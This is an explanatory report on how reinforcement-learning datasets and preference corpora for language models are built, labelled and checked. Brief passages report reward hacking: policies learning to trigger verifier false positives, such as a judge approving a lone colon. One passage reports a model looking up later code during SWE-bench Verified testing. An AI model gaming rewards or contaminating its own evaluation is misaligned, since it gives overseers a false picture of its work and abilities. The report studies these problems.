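# Datasets and benchmarks for reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

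## What a reinforcement learning dataset contains

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes responses to a set of prompts. A person, another model or a program judges the responses, and a training algorithm makes the better-judged ones more probable. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text. A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the research institute Ai2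 trained further from Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

Most developers put supervised fine-tuning between the two stages. Each record in its dataset holds a prompt and a response to imitate. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the response is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. The model trains to reproduce that reply token by token. Adding a curt reply and a label marking the courteous one as better turns the record into preference data. The reinforcement learning step itself needs only the prompt from the record, because the model writes the responses.

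A reinforcement learning dataset consists of prompts and a means of judging the responses a model writes during training. The prompts can come from a supervised dataset. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model first trained on 776,000 examples with solutions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 questions from the same collection, with no solutions to imitate. This second stage raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, although it introduced no new questions.

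A reviewer can find a mistake in supervised data by reading the text, but a mistake in reinforcement learning data is usually in how responses are graded, and it can go unnoticed until the model writes a response that triggers it.

### The training loop

The language model being trained is usually called the policy, and one complete attempt by the policy at a prompt is called a rollout. In each training cycle, the system draws a batch of prompts, the policy generates several rollouts for each, and a grader assigns every rollout a numerical reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more likely, and the next cycle starts with the updated policy. In *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, each cycle uses 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so training needs 8,192 scored responses before the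 first parameter update.

The rule behind the adjustment is the policy gradient. In the single-response case it reduces to

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to response y given prompt x, r is the reward and b is a baseline, for instance the average reward. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the parameters if y is to become more probable. The factor in front of it, the advantage, sets the size and sign of the move: a response that beats the baseline becomes more likely and one that falls short becomes less likely. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, explain, subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can make it much less erratic.

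Many recipes subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the starting model. The reward only approximates what the designer wants, and optimizing for it without limit can produce high scores and poor responses. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway.

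### Who or what judges the response

Liu and colleagues sort existing datasets by whether the judgements come from people, AI models, or programs. All three can judge responses to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "write a function that returns the median of a list", and the policy writes two programs that both sort the list. The first returns the element at the middle position. The second does the same for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the mean of the two central elements. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the first program returns 3 and the second returns 2.5, which is the median.

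When people are the judges, an annotator reads both programs and marks the averaging program as better. The dataset stores the prompt, the two programs and the label as a preference pair, but not the reason for the choice. Another annotator, in a hurry, might have preferred the shorter program, and the record would not show that the judgement was rushed. Training on such judgements is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

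An AI model can make the same comparison. This judge model receives the prompt, both programs and an instruction to pick the better one, and its choice goes into a record of the same form. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) lists UltraFeedback, a collection in which strong models wrote both the preferences and the critiques. A judge model can also grade a single response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with weights. For the median prompt, a rubric might give three points for correct results on lists of even length, one for sensible behaviour on an empty list and one for readable code. The middle-element program might then score one point out of five.

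Tests can score a program without comparisons or opinions. The dataset stores a test suite with the prompt, which checks that the function returns 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], 2.5 for the list [1, 2, 3, 4], and so on. The averaging program passes every test and earns a reward of 1, while the middle-element program fails one test and earns 0. For a mathematics question, the dataset would store an answer key, the reference answer that a checker compares with the policy's final answer. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the verifier is the rule, test suite or model with access to a reference that does the checking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the term RLVR to the Tülu 3 recipe and its popularity to the later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

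The three routes produce data that differ in whether they can be used to score new responses. A test suite can be applied to any program the policy writes later, and so can a rubric if a judge model is available to apply it. A preference pair compares two fixed texts, and the policy will probably never write either of them again. Training on new rollouts therefore requires some way to extend these preferences to responses that no annotator saw.

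### From preference pairs to a reward model

That something is a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding one small output layer. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

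Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the judge perceives the worth of each response with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, which has a skewed bell-shaped curve, the formula follows exactly. The probability that the judge picks a response is one half if the scores are equal, about 0.73 if that response scores 1 higher, and about 0.88 if it scores 2 higher.

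Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the averaging program at 2.0 and the middle-element program at 0.5. The difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the annotator prefers the averaging program. The loss is about 0.20 if the annotator did choose that program and 1.70 if the annotator clicked the wrong button. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.18 for the correct label and 0.82 for the mistaken one. Once the reward model has this ordering right, a single mislabelled pair therefore outweighs about four correct pairs of the same kind.

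The formula uses only the difference between the two scores for a prompt, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and no unique set of scores fits the data best. A reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore does not by itself show that the policy did better on the first. Because each response gets a single number, the reward model also cannot represent a cycle in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and can only treat such a pattern as error.

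### The group-relative advantage

Rewards from any of the three sources feed the same update, and the remaining question is what baseline to subtract. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a further model to predict the reward from each point in the response. That model is typically about as large as the policy, with the memory and computing costs to match. *DeepSeekMath* introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses the other rollouts at the same prompt as the yardstick. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

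$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy makes 8 attempts at the median prompt and 2 pass the tests. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The positive weights total 3.46 and the negative weights total −3.46. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. The figures here divide the summed squared deviations by 8, while software that divides by 7 gives weights of +1.62 and −0.54.

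Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If the reasoning behind a correct program includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those steps along with the rest, and only averaging over many rollouts can separate them from the useful ones. Subtracting the group mean also cancels any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for one prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation is more debatable. A correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one correct out of 8, but +1.00 if 4 of the 8 are correct. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes the advantages in the 2-in-8 case +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert adds that this also has a drawback, because the only correct rollout on a hard prompt may be the most instructive one in the batch.

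If all 8 rollouts pass or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty. A useful task is therefore one that the policy solves only sometimes. *DAPO* samples extra prompts during training and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. When the paper's improvements were added one at a time, this filter came last and brought the largest single gain, from 42 to 50 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), though some of that gain may depend on the earlier improvements.

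Sources differ on how often the starting model should solve a task for it to be useful in training. Lambert reports that many teams filter their prompts before training and keep those that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks, heard of much lower minimums, such as a pass rate of 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. Differences in group size probably explain part of the gap. If attempts are independent, a policy that solves a task 5% of the time will fail every attempt in about 66% of groups of 8, but in fewer than 4% of groups of 64. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that *DAPO*'s filter therefore tends to discard hard prompts when group size is fixed, and proposes using more rollouts on them instead.

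A task's pass rate depends on the policy attempting it. *DAPO* shows that the share of fully solved prompts rises during training, so a dataset becomes less useful as the policy improves. Tasks with a 0% pass rate may become learnable later in the run, but they may also be impossible or have a wrong answer key. Rewards alone cannot distinguish these flawed tasks from difficult ones.

### When the reward is wrong

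A verifier that gives a reward of 0 or 1 can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong response that earns the reward. If the test suite for the median prompt contains only lists of odd length, the middle-element program passes and the policy learns to write it. A false negative is a correct response that receives no reward. In an example from Gupta and Joshi, the policy answers "0.5", but the answer key holds "1/2" and the checker compares the two as strings.

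A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it fails to reward. The share of rewards that go to wrong responses therefore also depends on how often the policy solves the task. If both rates are 10% and the policy solves a hard task in 2 of every 100 rollouts, the verifier rewards on average 1.8 of the 2 correct rollouts and 9.8 of the 98 wrong ones, so about 84% of the rewards go to wrong responses. On a task that the policy solves half the time, only 10% of the same verifier's rewards go to wrong responses.

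Reward noise is a broader term for any gap between the reward given and the one the designer intended. It applies to graded scores as well as pass-or-fail checks, and it can arise outside the verifier. For example, training systems limit response length, and by default *DAPO* penalised responses cut off at the limit, including some whose reasoning was sound up to that point. Excluding those responses from the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. Every source of judgement has such gaps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) lists tests that cover few corner cases, imperfect human and synthetic labels, and judge models that are noisy and can be manipulated.

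What counts as noise also depends on the designer's goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if the designer wants right answers and a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. They also distinguish random errors from errors that depend on some feature of the response. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. For example, some judge models have approved a response consisting of a single colon, which a policy can learn to produce.

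### Datasets, environments and benchmarks

The typical prompt needs little more than a place to run the code. Many newer tasks need an environment, which is a setting in which the policy can act. Barber and Denain describe it as the set of actions open to the model and the surroundings that determine their effects. For a bug repair, the environment is a code repository with an operating system and tools, the task is to fix the bug, and a grader runs the tests. An imitation spreadsheet program can be used for hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. Some developers also use "environment" to include the task and its grader.

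In this report, a dataset is a collection of prompts or tasks assembled for training, with a means of judging the responses. A benchmark has the same ingredients but is assembled to measure models. Barber and Denain list three uses for the same task: reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and producing successful rollouts for a later model to imitate. An employee of one environment company estimated that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarking. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to GSM8K and MATH and also reported scores on both, so it classed them as in-domain. The model also improved on benchmarks that the reinforcement learning questions did not draw on, for example from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark.

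This double use is safe only if the test items are kept out of training. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to benchmark items or their solutions before or during the test. It can happen even without training. Barber and Denain point to a model that looked up later versions of the code it was supposed to fix while being tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug repairs.

The table lists corpora from four well-documented training recipes. Lambert gives the sizes for Tülu 3 and for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT inherited. The sizes are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the corpora. RLVR prompts in particular can support a lot of training, because the policy generates new rollouts each time a prompt is reused. At 512 prompts per batch, *DAPO* would use all its prompts in about 33 batches and could then start again.

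| Corpus | Year | Source of judgement | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, comparisons for the reward model | 2022 | People | 33,000 prompts |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning prompts | 2022 | Reward model fitted to people's comparisons | 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3, preference data | 2024 | AI models | about 1 million pairs |
| Tülu 3, RLVR prompts | 2024 | Programs | about 10,000 prompts |
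| DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning questions | 2024 | Reward model | about 144,000 questions |
| DAPO-Math-17K | 2025 | Program, against whole-number answers | 17,000 prompts |

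## Human preference comparisons

Before a reward model can learn from people's judgements, someone has to choose prompts, generate responses, tell annotators what to look for and combine their answers into one label. Each decision affects what the label means. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes these decisions for a corpus of 40,476 response pairs that Nvidia released in March 2025.

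### How a pair gets its label

Nvidia's team took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat-1M. The team sampled these prompts by language, or by topic and complexity, which keeps common requests from crowding out rare ones. For each prompt, two different models from a set of 17 each wrote a response. Many prompts were follow-up questions in a longer conversation, and for these, annotators judged only the last reply. The choice of models determines how hard the responses are to compare. A pair from a strong and a weak model is easy to label but does little to train the reward model to distinguish between two good answers.

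Annotators rated each pair on a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), or marked both responses as invalid. The scale had no option for a tie, so an annotator who saw no difference still had to favour one response. Each annotator also wrote a sentence or two of justification. Under the guidelines, they were to penalise replies in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

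In other corpora, annotators rate each response separately. Subtracting one rating from the other gives a preference, but a direct comparison might produce a different winner. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite psychology experiments from 1971 in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher.

Three to five annotators judged each Nvidia pair. The team discarded a pair if any annotator called both responses invalid. Otherwise, it took the three answers closest to each other. If those differed by more than 2, it discarded the pair; if not, it rounded their average to a whole number and used that as the label. For example, answers of −2, −1, +1, +2 and +3 would give the label +2, based on the last three, and the label would not show that two of the five annotators preferred the other response.

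Annotators may not all use the scale in the same way. The company Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and coding prompts, and another company, Translated, supplied annotators for the multilingual prompts. Labels from Scale AI's annotators cluster around −2 and +2, while those from Translated's cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two companies train their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts were also older and perhaps easier.

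### Checking the annotators

Preference labels are hard to mark right or wrong, because careful people may prefer different responses. Companies therefore mix in golden questions, which have known answers, to check annotators' work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good golden question has an answer that careful people agree on and looks like the other questions. They find candidates by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

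They then tested 90 paid annotators on Prolific. Some saw golden questions of this kind, and others saw attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every check right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and the gap was wider with golden questions. A strict pass mark can still exclude good workers. A careful annotator who agrees with the key 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of getting ten golden questions all right.

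Expert spot checks are another common method of checking annotators' work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who judges some share of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. If most comparisons are close, even careful labels look almost random. On three of four preference datasets, the best possible test needed roughly 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to tell careful work from partly careless work. The researchers consider this infeasible for an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, since a company with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

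Their alternative is to show the same pair to the same person twice. The probability of getting the same answer both times is

$$P(\text{same answer})=\frac{1+\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where δ is the share of careful judgements that still come down to a guess. This check needs no expert, and annotators need not share each other's tastes. But it measures only the product η(1 − δ). Someone who repeats 90% of their answers may have been careless on a fifth of the pairs, or may have read every pair carefully and been torn on a fifth of them. An annotator who always picks the longer response would pass with a perfect score.

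### The main corpora

OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts established much of the practice. Contractors read a post and picked the better of two summaries. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, and a ranking of 9 responses contains 36 pairs. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF in 2022, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful one. In a separate part of the project, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. For OpenAssistant in 2023, volunteers wrote the prompts and replies, then ranked the replies.

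Wang and colleagues rate HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant as low in quality because of weak models, limited quality control or both. Some later projects replaced human annotators with GPT-4, while Nvidia kept them and supervised them more closely. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the first corpus in Nvidia's HelpSteer series, reports that every annotation went through at least two human reviews. Annotators rated single responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2-Preference introduced the comparison scale and the filtering rule that HelpSteer3-Preference uses.

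PRISM and MultiPref, both from 2024, focus more on who the annotators are. PRISM recruited people from 75 countries to talk with various models and score the replies. MultiPref collected four labels for each pair, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes these experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

| Corpus | Year | Size | Who judged |
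|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | about 65,000 comparisons | Contractors |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 responses each | About 40 contractors |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | about 169,000 pairs | Crowdworkers |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | about 161,000 messages in 35 languages | More than 13,000 volunteers |
| HelpSteer | 2023 | 37,120 rated responses | About 200 people in the United States |
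| PRISM | 2024 | about 8,000 conversations | 1,500 participants |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 pairs | 227 crowdworkers and experts |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 pairs | 3 to 5 annotators per pair |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions |

These projects' agreement rates are hard to compare. In OpenAI's summarization work, researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons and with the contractors on about 77%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic reported only about 63% agreement between its researchers and the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. As Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?*, agreement can't be calculated for PRISM because only one participant rated each conversation.

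On MultiPref, Jha found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. This isn't directly comparable to InstructGPT's seemingly much better figure, because MultiPref lets annotators declare a tie, and a tie against a winner counts as a disagreement. In a version of the corpus that *ResponseRank* filtered by length, 26% of the labels were ties.

HelpSteer3-Preference has a much more flattering statistic, a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement expected by chance:

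$$\kappa=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The weighted version squares the distance between two labels, so −3 against +3 counts 36 times as much as +1 against +2. The team calculated it after removing outlying answers and the most contested pairs, which raises the score by construction. HelpSteer2, the previous corpus in the series, indicates how much annotators disagree before such filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classes 24% of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs as divergent, meaning that annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

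### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose that every pair has a better response and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=(1-e)^2+e^2=1-2e(1-e)$$

An agreement rate of 75% then implies an error rate of about 15%. The 63% agreement rate for HH-RLHF implies an error rate of about 25%, if researchers and crowdworkers err equally often.

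Now suppose nobody makes mistakes but people have different tastes. If a share p of them prefers one response, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is the same formula with p in place of 1 − e, so 75% agreement also fits a population in which about 85% sincerely prefer one response and 15% the other.

Indifference can also produce 75% agreement. If everyone recognises the winner in half of the pairs and chooses at random in the other half, agreement is 100% on the first half and 50% on the second, which averages 75%. A mixture of differing preferences and errors can produce about the same rate, for example if 95% of people prefer one response and everyone errs 11% of the time.

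An agreement rate does not show whether annotators made mistakes or really disagreed, although the remedies differ. If the cause is error, a majority vote among three annotators cuts the error rate from 15% to about 6%. If the cause is taste, the vote mostly hides the minority's preference. If people are indifferent, it records a random choice as a preference. Training a reward model does not separate these cases either, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns an 85–15 split into a score difference of about 1.7 whether the 15% were careless or sincere.

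Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would help show why they disagree. If their preferences sincerely differ, everyone would repeat their first answer. If the disagreement comes from random errors, people would contradict themselves on about a quarter of the pairs, spread across the whole corpus. If it comes from indifference, they would contradict themselves just as often, but only on the pairs where they had no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used corpora lack such repeated items.

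### Estimates of noise by dataset

Some researchers estimate label noise without collecting new human labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 38.97% for HH-RLHF, 3.58% for HelpSteer and 47.77% for SHP, which uses votes on Reddit comments as preferences. The estimates come from Cleanlab, a program that flags an item if a classifier's prediction conflicts strongly enough with the recorded label. The paper describes the flagged items only as "potentially" noisy and reports no human check of them.

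The estimates reflect the classifier as much as the labels. Pan and colleagues train models that score each response on its own. Their 321,600 HH-RLHF samples are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the corpus's public training set, which suggests that the classifier also saw each response without the other one in its pair. If so, it could reasonably predict "rejected" for a mediocre reply that was labeled "chosen" because the alternative was terrible. Cleanlab might then flag that label even though the annotator chose correctly.

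A classifier guessing at random would contradict half the labels in a balanced dataset, and SHP's figure of 39% is close to that. HelpSteer's annotators rated responses one at a time, so its labels suit this method better. Nvidia's stricter quality control may partly explain why HelpSteer's figure is only 4%, but the gap doesn't measure how many annotators in each project made mistakes.

### Annotator error and reliability weighting

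Some disagreement is clearly error. Ghafouri and colleagues found a case in PRISM where a model merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same participant scored that reply 1 one time and 47 another. Some participants in the Prolific experiment also seem to have been careless, since those who missed a golden question did worse on the other questions.

If error is the main problem, a developer can give more weight to reliable annotators. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) does this with a method from 1979. The method infers the most likely answer to each pair from everyone's votes and estimates how often each annotator gives that answer. It then recalculates the answers, giving better annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In a simple two-way choice, a vote from someone who is right with probability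 q gets the weight ln(q/(1 − q)), so one annotator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

The procedure assumes that each pair has a true answer, so if 15% of annotators sincerely hold a minority view, it will rate them as unreliable for that reason alone.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. They then compared the resulting models with older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judge picks the better response. Their method did better than standard training in 32 of 36 comparisons.

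With DPO and IPO, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.1 percentage points to a gain of 3.0. Gains with SimPO were larger, up to 20 points, but the largest only partly offset a drop caused by standard SimPO training on HelpSteer2, which had reduced Llama 3's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the new method, the win rate was 26.1%.

It is less clear whether the gains came from knowing which annotators to trust. With DPO on MultiPref, re-estimating the labels alone raised Llama 3's Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 45.4%, while weighting pairs by consensus without re-estimation lowered it to 42.5%. Re-estimation also increased the share of pairs classed as ties, which are left out of training, from 12% to 29%. Dropping the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence instead gave 45.2%. On this benchmark, at least, most of the benefit could come from leaving out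 doubtful pairs.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as if it were a separate annotator. Their method still helped in most comparisons. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a similar approach that also improved results on MultiPref. It gave low weight to a minority of annotators, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor work. Huang and colleagues found that their own lowest-scoring annotators were mainly people with too few labels for a stable estimate.

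### Differences in values

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as noise. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. One answer gives 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another gives 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Both make sense to people who live there, but a system that keeps only the winning response rewards just one.

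The team asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three participants saw each prompt and could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants.

That figure is weaker evidence of differing values than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more majority-backed responses. The count therefore shows only that people often find several answers acceptable. Better evidence of differing values comes from the participants' written reasons, some of which reflect coherent local or cultural perspectives, and from a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite. In that survey, 73% of Malay respondents favoured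 continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups), while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment.

MultiPref can be used to compare groups of annotators. Jha selected the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of these pairs. Across the whole corpus, the two groups disagreed about as often when the two models differed widely in quality as when they were evenly matched.

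Reversals alone do not prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Leaving ties aside, two groups with identical preferences would produce about the same share of reversals if everyone erred independently 18% of the time. Jha also found that both groups ranked the six models in the corpus identically, so the reversals largely cancelled out in the averages. They may not cancel out for a reward model, which learns from individual labels. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the disagreement but did not test this.

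### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic concern, that some annotators have no preference to report. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about, and that their answers change when they are asked again.

PRISM happens to include 683 cases in which a participant scored identical or nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of them, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request with much the same content.

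The paper then classifies the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM that involved exactly the same text. It attributes 57% of these cases to people having no real attitude and 32% to preferences formed on the spot, for instance about whether a neutral answer on Kanye West as a role model was balanced or evasive. The classification depends partly on the content, because the paper assumes that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about.

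Another problem is that both datasets use scores rather than comparisons. Someone whose sense of the scale drifts between sessions might still prefer the same response each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete responses is often easier, and that clear differences in quality probably elicit stable preferences. They expect preferences to be less stable on questions of value, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

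Carelessness could also explain the results, although the paper reports that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and depend on the wording and content of the prompt. Demographic and psychological traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent, so recruiters could not easily screen those people out.

Annotator inconsistency can change which prompts a dataset labels as harmful. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters rather than reliable ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting such labels would produce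 a better reward model.

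## Preference labels written by AI models

The main reason to use an AI model instead of a human annotator to compare responses is that it costs less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI label cost less than a tenth as much as a human one.

### How a judge model labels a pair

The judging prompt that Lee and colleagues used at Google had up to four parts: instructions describing the task, optional worked examples, the text with two candidate responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". The judge model's next token should be "1" or "2". The team rescaled the model's probabilities for these two tokens to add up to 1, which gives a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4. A reward model trained on this label settles at a score difference of about 0.4, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.6. Training on a hard label, which records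 only the winner, keeps pushing the two scores apart.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing consistently brought its labels closer to human ones. Worked examples and more detailed instructions helped on only some tasks.

The order of the responses also affects which one the judge picks, especially with smaller judges, so the team ran every comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose a judge compares the two median programs and gives the averaging program a probability of 0.85 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second. The average is 0.70. A judge that always picked the first response would average 0.5 on every pair, so its labels would be useless but would not favour either response.

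A judge can also score each response separately. In one of the team's experiments, the judge rated a response from 1 to 10, and the score was the average of the ten numbers weighted by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the ratings 6, 7 and 8, the score is their weighted average, 7.1. The team rescaled this score and used it directly as the reward, without preference pairs or a reward model.

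Other projects collect scores for several attributes and then convert them into preference pairs, and the conversion rule can determine which response wins. Suppose response A scores 5 for following instructions, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while response B scores 4, 4, 4 and 3. A wins 4.0 to 3.75 on a plain average, but B wins 3.8 to 3.6 if truthfulness counts double.

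Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback sometimes have the same score, which makes the label arbitrary. They used mean scores to make pairs from HelpSteer2, whose human ratings include one for verbosity. If the mean covered every attribute, a response could be chosen partly for being wordier.

### Preferences from principles and from authorship

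Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, gives the model that judges responses a written standard instead of leaving it to decide what makes one better. In the first stage, a model criticised and revised its own responses to provocative prompts and was then trained on the revisions. In the second, a model compared pairs of responses using a principle drawn from a short list, such as choosing the less harmful one. These choices supplied the labels for harmlessness, while people supplied those for helpfulness.

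Written principles let outsiders see what the judge was supposed to reward, and the developer can change them and relabel the data. The judge may still apply the principles poorly. Lee and colleagues note that Anthropic's project did not directly compare the effects of AI and human labels.

Some datasets use no judge and assume the preference from which model wrote each response. For Olmo 3 in 2025, Ai2 paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and labeled the larger model's response as better. This assumption is probably right for most hard prompts. On easy prompts, both responses may be correct, and training on the label then favors whatever else distinguishes the larger model's writing.

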